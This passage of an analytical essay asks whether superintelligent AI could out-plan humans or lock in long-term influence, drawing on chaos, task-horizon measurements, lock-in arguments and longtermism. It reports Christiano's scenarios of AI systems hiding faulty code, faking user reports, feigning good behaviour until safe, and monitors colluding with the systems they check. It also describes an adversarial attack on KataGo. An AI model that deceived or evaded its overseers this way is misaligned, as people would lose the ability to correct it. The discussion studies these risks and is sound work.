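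### Growth that has not levelled off

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objects that the appeal to chaos fits only systems that stay within bounds, where an early lead eventually stops mattering. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries and are still far from any physical ceiling. A lead in them can therefore last, and an AI may have plenty of room to plan better than people do.

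Suppose two firms start at the same size. One grows by 7 per cent a year and the other by 5 per cent, because the first firm's managers make slightly better decisions every month. After fifty years the first firm is 2.6 times as large as the second, even if neither ever had a useful sales forecast for more than a year ahead.

Barak divides the future into a predictable part, which includes trends such as growth, and a chaotic part, which in the long run is only noise. He thinks fairly simple rules capture the predictable part best. He argues that complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise, and refers to theorems about Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer.

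In a made-up example, a planner has reports on 21 independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and each report is 95 per cent reliable. If the right decision depends on whether most of the facts are true, the planner gets it right about 86 per cent of the time. If it depends on whether an odd number of them are true, a single wrong report reverses the answer, and the planner is right only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. An elaborate plan that works only if every detail is as expected resembles the second case.

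This supports Barak's preference for simple rules in a noisy world, but not the conclusion that humans would do about as well as a superintelligence. Simple rules can be very hard to find. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, yet for most of history nobody knew it. A superintelligence might find simple rules about economies or politics that people have missed.

Kosoy also replied that many processes run at once on different timescales, and that the fast ones often settle into a balance that influences the slower ones. A planner can start with the slow processes and work back to the faster ones. A city might decide which districts should grow over fifty years, then which railway lines to build in the next ten, and then which land to buy this year, without forecasting the traffic on a particular morning. Kosoy offered only the beginnings of a mathematical theory. The approach also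 works only where the fast processes settle, and some, such as a riot or a bank run, can instead change the course of the slow ones.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that an argument like Barak and Edelman's must also allow for the progress people still expect humans to make. Barak and Edelman say that the scientific revolution increased world GDP about 10,000-fold, even though people had much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. They conclude that a society's accumulated knowledge matters more than the intelligence of any one member. That may be right, but it doesn't favour humans over AI systems, which can also divide up work, share results and build on earlier discoveries.

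### Losing control without being outplanned

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agrees with much of the 2022 essay. He thinks AI will probably do best, relative to people, at short, well-defined decisions, and he also doubts that an AI would defeat humanity with a brilliant long-range plan. But he describes two ways people might lose control to AI systems that plan no better than people do.

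In one scenario, a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it when the software seems to work well in the hour after launch. This training favours good code, but also code that hides faults or fakes users' reports. Months later the company discovers some of the tampering and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may then learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that somebody would eventually discover. In the latter case, the company has unintentionally trained the AI to care about the distant future. Christiano guessed a 40 per cent chance of significant problems of this sort if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

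In the other, an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. If it understands that poor results would lead its developers to change that goal, it has a reason to perform well until it is safe to stop. It then appears to behave in training just as an AI without such a goal would. Christiano gave this about a 25 per cent chance of becoming a serious problem that simple remedies would not fix.

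In both cases the AI systems would rely on speed and short-term skill. There would also be many of them, and people would depend on other AI systems to keep them in check. If the systems doing the checking had similar faults, they might join the ones they were supposed to check. So the tools that Barak and Edelman treat as helping humans might not keep doing so.

Edelman replied that companies would have to overlook the problem, or the AI systems would have to conceal it almost perfectly. A firm that uses a dishonest AI is likely to suffer for it, much as a firm with dishonest accountants does. He added that the loss-of-control argument succeeds only if practically every powerful AI develops hidden long-term goals, since honest ones could otherwise help people resist. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks disaster is certain, but Christiano's worry requires only enough dishonest systems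 to overwhelm the rest.

Barak now works on AI alignment at OpenAI and teaches at Harvard. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he argues that current models fail in ways related to the task they were given. A model may take instructions too literally or break an obvious rule to finish the task, but it does not generally pretend to work while pursuing a goal of its own. If that remains true, one AI can monitor another without the two conspiring. Barak acknowledges that scheming might emerge in more capable models, and he expects careful monitoring during training to give some warning.

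In Christiano's scenarios, the risk depends less on how well an AI can plan far ahead. An AI doesn't need to know what the world will be like in fifty years to disable the people who could switch it off today. His scenarios leave open whether it could then bring about a particular state of the world fifty years later.

### Being better than the opponent

In a contest, an agent needs to foresee and react better than its opponents, which it can do while foreseeing very little. A small advantage in the short term can then become nearly decisive in the long term. Suppose two firms compete in a series of independent rounds, and neither can predict anything beyond the current round. A firm with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round has an 84 per cent chance of winning the majority of 101 rounds and a 99.9 per cent chance of winning the majority of 1,001.

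This doesn't contradict Barak and Edelman's premise about forecasts, which concerns a decision made once whose effects arrive much later. Here the better firm gets to use its advantage again in every round. But it must survive long enough to do so. Suppose 20 units of money are at stake, the loser of each round pays the winner one unit, and play continues until somebody has nothing left. A player who starts with a units and wins each round with probability p ends up with everything with probability

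(1 − rᵃ)/(1 − r²⁰), where r = (1 − p)/p.

With p at 55 per cent, a player who starts with half the money wins 88 per cent of the time. One who starts with a single unit wins only 19 per cent of the time, because a few early losses usually end the game. That is still much better than the 5 per cent chance the player would have if both sides were equally skilled. But a newly built AI facing established institutions might be closer to the one-unit start than to an even one.

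Barak's later writing relies more on this kind of argument than on the limits of foresight. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he says that the damage an AI can do depends on its "relative power, not its absolute power". He gives the example of North Korea, which might have ruled the world two hundred years ago with its present weapons but is now poor and isolated. He grants that a superintelligence with no rivals would succeed if it set out to destroy humanity. If there were many superintelligences, he thinks defenders could stay ahead as long as more computing power went into protecting people than into attacking them.

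Barak acknowledges that intelligence may not help attackers and defenders equally. If a virus took weeks to design but years to protect everyone against, defenders with twice the computing power could still lose. Barak thinks the resources needed for very large attacks grow faster than the attacks' size, which would favour the defence. He gives reasons and examples but no measurements.

One of his examples fits awkwardly with the 2022 essay. He suggests that many famous surprise attacks, from Pearl Harbor to Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, would not have happened if the attackers had been better at predicting the outcome, because the attacks mostly failed to advance their aims. If so, better judgement about consequences years away would have been extremely valuable to them. Perhaps the attackers could have foreseen this with ordinary human intelligence but were unwilling to look.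 Either way, they needed to foresee only the broad outcome of the war, not its details, to see that attacking was a mistake.

### Opponents who hide, randomise and adapt

Opponents can take away some of the advantage of greater intelligence by acting randomly. Someone who chooses among rock, paper and scissors by secretly rolling a die will win, lose and draw equally often against any opponent who has to choose at the same time. Greater intelligence doesn't help the opponent, because the rolls have no pattern to predict. A robot hand at the University of Tokyo wins at this game only because it sees the human hand begin to move.

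Barak similarly argues in his 2026 essay that a much more intelligent player could predict the other side's strategy, though not its random choices, and might also know of moves the other side has never thought of. Randomising protects the other side only against moves it knows about. Suppose a smuggler can use either of two roads and a guard can watch only one. If the guard chooses at random, he catches half the shipments on average, however clever the smuggler is. But if the smuggler discovers a tunnel the guard doesn't know about, the guard catches none.

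Being unpredictable also means sometimes choosing a worse option. A general who sometimes sends supplies over a dangerous mountain pass, so that the enemy can't predict the route, will lose some of them there. Concealment can slow people down. Officials who discuss their plans only in person leave fewer traces for an AI to read, but they work more slowly, which adds to the AI's existing advantage in speed.

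Opponents who learn can sometimes beat a much stronger player. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it was weak enough for human amateurs to beat easily. It won by tricking KataGo into misjudging large circular groups of stones, and a human expert learned to do the same without a computer's help.

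So a player can be much stronger overall and still have a weakness that a weaker opponent can exploit. But KataGo did not learn from its defeats during these games, and the program that beat it had practised against it a great many times. An AI trying to take power would presumably change its methods after a setback, and its human opponents might get only one or two chances to study it.

### Long tasks and long foresight

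Since 2022 AI systems have become able to do much longer tasks. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak says that abilities are still improving exponentially, and that the "METR graph" shows this most clearly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test set cannot reliably measure tasks longer than that.

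This measures how long a task AI can complete, not how far ahead it can predict, so it doesn't refute the claim that AI does worst over long horizons. A 16-hour programming task has many steps, and the AI can run its code after each one, read the error messages and try again. It doesn't need to foresee in the first hour what it will be doing in the sixteenth. Similarly, a translator can work on a novel for a year while predicting only how readers will understand the next sentence.

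The arithmetic of the two abilities is different as well. Suppose a task consists of steps that must all succeed, and the AI succeeds at each one independently with probability p. The longest task it completes half the time then has

ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. If p is 99 per cent this is 69 steps, and if p is 99.9 per cent it is 693. Making a tenth as many errors allows tasks ten times as long, whereas in a chaotic system, making the initial error ten times smaller only adds a fixed amount of time to the forecast. Akshit Sinha and colleagues make the point about task length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), and warn that real errors are not independent. Models became more likely to make mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in front of them.

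Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for someone running a company or seizing power. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's data fit fairly well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. If so, an AI that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. It would be more reliable if it could notice and repair failures, as with the plot with fifty links.

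Tests in which AI systems run businesses come closer to the comparison that Barak and Edelman had in mind. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models manage a vending machine in a simulation spanning months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it once. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In some, the model misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and then rarely recovered.

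Anthropic tried something similar with a real shop in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Anthropic's model Claude ran the shop for about a month and lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, which approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

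The models in these tests are now old, and their failures had little to do with the limits of foresight. A model can avoid selling something for less than it cost without forecasting far ahead. Even if a model stopped making such mistakes and ran a shop well by ordinary standards, that would not show whether it could choose a better ten-year strategy than a human with an AI adviser.

Barak and Edelman also gave a reason why long-term planners might be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and developers reward it for good results. If the reward comes only at the end, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, 37 per cent of attempts at a 100-step task reach the reward. For a 1,000-step task, only about one attempt in 23,000 does, so the system has almost nothing to learn from.

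This exponential decline depends on the dead ends. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman varied the horizon of a toy task that had no dead ends and was based on recognising handwritten digits. With a longer horizon, models needed more experience to reach a given performance, but the rate at which larger models and more experience improved the results hardly changed. The problem also shrinks as systems get better. If the chance of a dead end falls to 0.1 per cent per step, 37 per cent of attempts at the 1,000-step task succeed.

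In 2022, Barak and Edelman could fairly say that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a language model, R1-Zero, by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers. The model learned to write thousands of words of reasoning before it answered, and its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 16 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek could let it try each problem many times and check the answers immediately. Barak and Edelman had pointed out that this is what makes chess suitable for such training, and that nobody can reset the real world and try again. A developer who rewarded ten-year business strategies by their results would have to wait ten years for each batch of rewards. Rewarding early signs of success would be quicker, but it would train the AI to produce those signs,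 whether or not its strategies would succeed.

They also doubted that intelligence gives much advantage in manipulating people, and compared manipulation to persuading a dog to give up a bone. This opinion has held up less well. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters, though apparently more through speed than insight.

Barak now writes more confidently about planning by AI. In the 2026 essay he discusses an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Even a summary of the model's reasoning filled 125 pages. Barak writes that this is "clearly a model that can conceive and execute long-term plans". But the 2022 essay classed scientific papers as short-term work, however long they take to write, because readers can judge them on their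 own merits. Mathematicians could check the refutation in this way, without waiting for later events.

A direct test of the 2022 claim would randomly assign companies either an AI chief executive or a human one with AI advisers, then compare the companies after ten years. By then the AI systems tested would be long out of date.

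## Can an agent's influence outlast its foresight?

Feedback gives an agent control only while the agent keeps observing and acting. If somebody switches off the controller that holds the logistic map's insect population near its target, a deviation of 0.002 grows to about 0.2 in seven steps. The population then varies as chaotically as it would have without the controller.

Readers of Heninger and Johnson raised this objection on LessWrong. One wrote that controlling a chaotic system takes "ongoing intervention", so an agent that loses contact with the system also loses control of it. If a person's mind is chaotic, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to free it from a mildly superintelligent AI's influence. The persuasion experiments fit this view, since most of the AI systems' effect on opinions had disappeared when the researchers asked again months later.

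A comment in the same discussion suggests that the agent could get round this problem by planting an "agent glider", which repairs itself and keeps correcting the world towards the agent's original aim. The name comes from the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells in which a small pattern called a glider rebuilds itself as it moves. A thermostat in an empty house also keeps correcting the temperature, but it will eventually break because nothing repairs it. Lasting influence therefore requires successors that can repair or replace themselves.

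Life on Earth is evidence that self-repair can preserve information for billions of years. Parts of the genes for ribosomes, which build proteins, are almost the same in bacteria and in people, although their last common ancestor lived more than three billion years ago. Cells repair damage to their DNA, and cells with badly damaged ribosome genes die, so these genes persist without any forecast of the future. But evolution preserves only what helps organisms reproduce, so an agent with some other aim would need successors that correct errors by the agent's standard.

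### An institution that guards a goal

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that humans can, would make such successors possible. They think AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed statements of many different values perfectly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. This would be an extreme form of lock-in, where some feature of the world lasts for a very long time and resists change.

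Human institutions drift partly because their members die and people who want different things replace them. Digital minds need not age, and a computer can copy a file exactly. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he imagines a power that dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force forever.

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
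2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. This step is a form of feedback, since the institution measures its drift from a fixed reference and corrects it. None of the four steps requires a forecast of the distant future.

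They do require many other things. The first step assumes that developers can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. If developers get the goal slightly wrong, the later steps will preserve the mistake.

The institution also needs enough power to suppress any challenge. Finnveden and colleagues consider a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* quotes this premise and remarks that the danger is then a possible effect of near world peace. That is a fair comment, but it covers only one route to lock-in. MacAskill thinks AI could speed up technical progress so much that a small lead would give one country or alliance a decisive advantage. He adds that rivals could instead sign a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to enforce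 it.

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and there is much less afterward. Lock-in in this sense is a fall in entropy, and it can happen without anyone choosing the result. Two countries that blundered into a war that killed everyone would have locked in a world without people, although neither wanted it. Lock-in counts as steering only if the agent was aiming for the possibilities that remain.

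### Five copies and a shared flaw

Suppose the institution keeps five copies of its goal, and in each period every copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupt, independently of the others. At the end of the period the institution compares the copies and replaces any that disagree with the majority. It loses the goal only if at least three copies go wrong in the same period. The probability of that is

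10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

where 10 is the number of ways to pick three copies out of five, and 5 the number of ways to pick four. So a majority fails about once in 100,000 periods. With seven copies it fails about once in 3 million periods, and with eleven about once in 2 billion.

Most of this gain comes from the repairs. If nobody compares or replaces the copies, a single copy has a 50% chance of being corrupt after 69 periods, and there is the same chance that most of a set of five are corrupt.

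The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose one in every hundred corruptions has a cause that affects all the copies at once, such as a flaw in the program that compares them. Such an event happens once in 10,000 periods on average, and extra copies don't protect against it. The institution with five copies now loses its goal about once in 9,100 periods, and even one with a million copies loses it about once in 10,000.

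Engineers have met this problem in practice. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two navigation computers so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same software, and they shut down within a tenth of a second of each other when a number grew too large for it to handle. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

Copies of an AGI would share every weakness of the original. The trick that beats the Go program KataGo works on any copy of KataGo. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a government would have no ordinary dissidents, but a delusion that affected one copy might affect them all. An institution could protect itself by using guardians of several designs, but the guardians might interpret its goal differently, and the institution would have to decide which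 was right.

### From ten years to ten million

MacAskill defends "persistent path-dependence", a broader claim than the one about AGI institutions. He argues that some events that could easily have gone another way will have effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change how good the future is. He estimates, by judgement rather than from a model, that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value.

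He argues that the future could become fixed even though almost nothing in history has, because the main causes of past change may come to an end. He compares this to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers have always died, but digital ones need not, and medicine might keep biological ones alive. Children have never fully shared their parents' values, but most future minds may be AI systems whose values their makers could choose. A dictator could then design subjects who approve of him, and would not need to spy on them. People might also edit their own minds so that no evidence could change a belief they want to keep. Once everything that can be invented has been, new technology would cause no further upheavals.

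Not all of this has to exist at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can entrench itself for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, then uses the twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

To see what it would take, suppose that each of these stages has a 10 per cent chance of failing. The government then has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten stages, which last about 10,000 years in all, and a 12 per cent chance of completing twenty, which last about 10 million. If the chance of failure also halves from each stage to the next, the government has an 81 per cent chance of never falling. But if its risk stays at 10 per cent for every ten years, it has practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years. In general, when the risk at time t is r(t) per year, the chance of surviving until time T is

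exp(−∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt).

The chance that an agent's influence lasts forever is above zero only if the yearly risks of losing it add up to a finite total. So influence can last indefinitely if the risk falls fast enough, but a constant risk, however low, will eventually end it.

MacAskill doesn't estimate how likely any stage is to succeed. The record of human institutions is discouraging. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in 2009 that half of national constitutions last no more than about nineteen years. If every constitution faced the same yearly risk of ending, the chance of one lasting as long as the American constitution has would be about 1 in 6,000. The American constitution probably faced a much lower risk than most, though the United States may instead have been extraordinarily lucky.

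MacAskill suggests that the American founders may end up influencing the very distant future, if the United States is first to build superintelligence and bases the institutions it sets up on the founders' liberal ideas. The founders could not have predicted any of this. But they included an amendment procedure in the Constitution so that later generations could correct it without replacing it.

### How effects fade

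In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models how the effects of an action disappear. He is examining longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future, and he separates two objections to it. The first is that nothing we can do would make a lasting difference, even if we knew the consequences of every action. The second is that some actions would make a lasting difference, but we can't tell which. The limiting argument about superintelligence is closer to the second, because it is based on the agent's ignorance rather than its weakness.

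Tarsney considers attempts to move the world from one lasting condition into a better one. Some differences last easily. He grants that someone who buries a rustproof object deep underground can be fairly sure it will still be there in a million years. But such an object doesn't matter to anyone.

More important effects can be cancelled by what Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper describes two types. A negative event undoes the better condition that an action brought about, as when a later plague kills a population that an earlier vaccine had saved. A positive event would have brought about the better condition even if nobody had acted, so the original action again has no lasting effect.

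If events that would nullify an effect arrive at random at a rate of r per year, the chance that the effect survives for t years is e^(−rt), and its half-life is (ln 2)/r years. The half-life is about 693 years at a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, and about 693,000 years at a rate of one in a million a year. The table gives the chance that an effect survives for different lengths of time.

| Rate of nullifying events | Half-life | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives 1 billion years |
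|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 693 years | 37% | Practically never | Practically never |
| 0.0135% a year | 5,100 years | 87% | Practically never | Practically never |
| One in a million a year | 693,000 years | 99.9% | 37% | Practically never |
| 1% per million years | 69 million years | 99.999% | 99% | 0.004% |

The rate of 0.0135 per cent is the break-even point in the version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* published in the journal *Synthese*. Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life in total. Research on preventing pandemics would, on his deliberately cautious estimate, raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion. If humanity's descendants later spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the research does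 more good on average as long as r is below 0.0135 per cent.

In that scenario, the amount of value at stake each year grows roughly as the cube of time, since a civilisation expanding at a steady speed fills a growing sphere. The total is then proportional to

∫₀^∞ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴,

so a rate ten times lower makes the total 10,000 times larger. If people stay on Earth and their numbers stop growing, the total is proportional to 1/r, and the same change makes it only ten times larger.

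Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust to someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it rests on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Suppose a planner is 99 per cent sure that r, the annual chance that the effect ends, is 0.1 per cent, but allows a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a million. The effect then lasts about 11,000 years on average, and 91 per cent of that comes from the unlikely case. Yet the effect has only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 10,000 years. A high expected value can justify trying to influence the distant future, but it doesn't make the attempt likely to succeed.

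An agent's effect on the probability of a chosen outcome can also fade when no single event cancels it. Tarsney mentions a society whose moral values follow a random walk, with each step equally likely to make them better or worse. Someone who pushes the society one step in the better direction raises its expected position by one step forever. But if many generations of random changes have given its position a standard deviation of a hundred steps, the push makes the society only about 0.4 percentage points more likely to be on the better side of its starting point.

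### The argument that everything washes out

Schwitzgebel is more sceptical in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He gives three versions of an argument that we cannot be justified in believing that anything we could do now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now.

The most abstract version of this problem arises if the universe lasts forever. Almost any act, even raising a hand, would then have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones, and nobody could add them up to compare one act with another. An agent that wants only to keep a particular institution in place next century, and again the century after, avoids this problem because it doesn't need to add up all the consequences of its acts.

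Schwitzgebel's argument from cluelessness is that we can't tell which acts would be good for the world in a billion years. To show how easy it is to make up a case even for nuclear war, he supposes that a war now would have a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity, but would frighten any survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 per cent per century. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would then rise from 13.3 to 14.0 per cent. He thinks we have no good way to choose between this story and one in which the war makes long-term survival less likely.

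He argues that even if we could guess which acts would help, their expected influence would be negligible. If the chain of causes from an act to its intended result has a 50 per cent chance of breaking each century, it has less than one chance in 10^1,000,000 of lasting a billion years. He also tries much more favourable assumptions, including that the chance of a break falls to 1 per cent per million years once humanity has survived the next 10,000 years, but the chain still has only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting that long.

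In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions how many decisions longtermism applies to. He accepts that a philanthropist free to support any cause might do well to pick one aimed at the distant future, but he thinks longtermism rarely applies to other decisions. A superintelligence deciding who will control the world's armies would be in a highly unusual position, so we can't infer much about it from Thorstad's view of ordinary decisions.

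### An agent that can change the odds

Tarsney's nullifying events are exogenous, meaning that the original action doesn't affect how often they happen. This assumption fits a donor who gives money once. But a superintelligence that stayed in power, or left capable successors, could watch for plagues, rebellions and rival inventions and stop many of them.

Such a reduction in risk has to last to matter much. If an effect has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year, it lasts 1,000 years on average. Removing all the risk for one year adds one year to that average, while halving the risk permanently adds 1,000. Thorstad has elsewhere argued against the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of catastrophe is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Anyone who expects lock-in must similarly assume that the risk to the institution will fall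 greatly and permanently.

The agent probably can't remove every risk. If it cut a risk of 0.1 per cent a year by 99 per cent, a risk of one in 100,000 a year would remain, and the half-life would be about 69,000 years. That is far beyond any forecast of human affairs, but well short of a billion years. Schwitzgebel's figures for a billion years therefore still apply unless the remaining risk also keeps falling.

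His reason for doubting the influence of people alive today applies much less to such an agent. He points out that hundreds of billions of other people would have lived before an act now could lead to a trillion descendants, and that all of them would be closer to the distant future and better placed to change it. A superintelligence that survived, or was followed by faithful copies, would be among those later actors. The argument from cluelessness is also weaker against it, because an agent that will still exist in a thousand years doesn't have to decide now what to do then.

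In discussing lock-in by AI, Schwitzgebel says he thinks a rigid system of government might be more likely to perish, because it could not adapt to problems that nobody foresaw. He also doubts that we could bind creative and intelligent descendants to our values forever. MacAskill would answer that the descendants might not want to rebel if somebody had designed their preferences. That would remove one threat to the government, but a population designed never to question its rulers might be slow to notice the rulers' mistakes.

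### Drift from within

Even an institution with no enemies could lose its original goal by changing itself. But a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself, as Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016. It judges every possible change by its current goal and rejects any that would serve that goal less well.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect. In its model, the agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number below 1. With γ at 0.99, the highest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

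They first let the agent choose imperfectly, so that its plan may fall short of the best possible total by up to ε. If it can also rewrite itself, then after t steps the value it loses from that point on can be as large as

ε/γ^(t−1),

until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The loss can therefore grow exponentially, and this happens because the agent cares less about later rewards. Suppose ε is 0.01, and the agent replaces itself with a successor that works perfectly for 917 steps and then does nothing forever. By the agent's present reckoning, this costs only 100 × 0.99⁹¹⁷, or about 0.01, so the mistake is within its tolerance. But once the 917 steps are over, everything it could still have gained is lost. An agent that can't rewrite itself stays within ε of the best choice at every step.

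Making ε a hundred times smaller delays the collapse by only 458 steps. The delay grows with the logarithm of the agent's precision, just as the range of a forecast does in a chaotic system. Heavier discounting brings the collapse sooner. With γ at 0.9, an ε of 0.01 can lead to total failure after 66 steps.

Tětek and colleagues then considered an agent that chooses perfectly but has limited knowledge. Its probabilities for its next observation are always within a small error of the correct ones. This agent can also lose a lot. With γ at 0.99 and an error of up to 0.001, their upper limit on the loss is 18 out of 100. But the limit is the same after a thousand steps as at the start, because the agent judges each possible change by beliefs that are nearly right and rejects changes that look harmful. The same holds if it has a slightly wrong idea of the goal its designers intended, or discounts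 the future too heavily.

In this model, ignorance alone doesn't make an agent drift away from its goal, but small errors of choice can. The result assumes that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, that doing so has no direct effect on the world, and that its goal neither rewards nor penalises the change. It also assumes that nobody else can correct the agent, that the agent discounts the future exponentially, and that a clear boundary separates it from its surroundings. Finally, it assumes a limit on the reward at each step and a fixed maximum size for each kind of error. Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case and don't claim that every such agent would do so badly.

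The assumption about knowledge requires only that the agent have accurate probabilities for its next observation, given everything it has seen so far. An agent in a chaotic world can often have those. But the assumption fails if a surprise makes even the next prediction badly wrong.

An agent with unlimited computing power might choose perfectly, in which case its limited knowledge would cause no drift in the model. But any machine that people could build would make some wrong choices. Reloading the original agent to check its successors, as MacAskill suggests, might catch these errors, but the model doesn't cover this because it leaves out outside correction. The check would also work only if no successor had already abolished it.

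### Keeping a feature or choosing a world

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could preserve a detailed statement of its values, but doing so would not determine the details of the future. Librarians can preserve every word of a cookbook for a thousand years without knowing what anyone will eat for dinner. Similarly, an institution that forbids private armies could succeed for a million years while languages, cities and fashions change in ways its founders could not have predicted.

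An agent could also achieve some detailed aims. It could store the plans of a cathedral and instruct its successors to build it in a million years. It wouldn't need to forecast that year's politics or weather, because the successors would deal with both then. But an agent can't settle every detail this way. The data-rate theorem implies that each detail that drifts independently needs its own observations and corrections. The chance of preserving every detail also falls as the number of details grows. If each independently has a 99 per cent chance of lasting, there is an 82 per cent chance that twenty all last, but only a 0.004 per cent chance that a thousand do.

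How long an influence lasts can depend on how broadly we describe it. The American founders wanted a republic, and the country still is one. They also wanted state legislatures to choose the senators, but an amendment gave that choice to voters in 1913. MacAskill acknowledges that it is hard to say when a condition has persisted, because too loose a definition counts almost anything as lock-in, while too strict a definition misses a society that keeps changing but only within a narrow range. He cares most about values, including any rules for how those values may change. An agent that locked in such rules would influence the future without choosing the future's final values.

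### Surprises, distances and strangers

An institution doesn't have to predict a particular threat to survive it. A fire brigade doesn't know which house will burn next, but it knows what fires are like and usually arrives while there is still something to save. But an institution meant to last millions of years would also face threats unlike any it had seen, and some might destroy it before it understood them.

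It would be very hard to show in advance that the risk from such threats was low. If an institution has lasted T years without a disaster, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its yearly risk is below about 3/T. After a thousand years that limit is 0.3 per cent, and an institution with that yearly risk has a half-life of only 231 years. Showing from experience alone that the risk was below one in a million a year would take 3 million years without a disaster, or a thousand years without one at 3,000 similar institutions. Even then, all 3,000 could share a flaw that had not yet caused trouble. Predictions of lock-in for trillions of years therefore rest on arguments about how the institution works. MacAskill's hope that inventions will eventually run out also rests on argument, because by Popper's reasoning, people who thought they had discovered everything could not know what they had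 missed.

Spreading through space would protect an institution from disasters that strike a single planet. MacAskill estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at nearly the speed of light. Unlike a probe that nobody can steer after launch, each spacecraft could carry an AGI that corrects its own mistakes on arrival, along with tiny robots to build an industrial base.

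The founders could not correct distant settlements from home. The far edge of the galaxy's disk is at least 130,000 light years away, so a question and its answer would take at least 260,000 years. If departures from the founders' goal doubled every century, they would double 2,600 times before the reply arrived. Each settlement would so need its own copies of the goal and its own means of repair. If there were a million settlements, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of departing from the goal in any year, about one would do so each year at first.

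Whether the other settlements could bring a stray one back depends on how easy it is to defend a star system. MacAskill thinks defending one may be much easier than conquering it, and that whoever first settled each system might then hold it indefinitely. This would preserve the original division of territory, but it would also protect any settlement that had abandoned the founders' goal, since the loyal ones could not conquer it either. Without some way of winning such settlements back, half of the million would have abandoned the goal after about 693,000 years.

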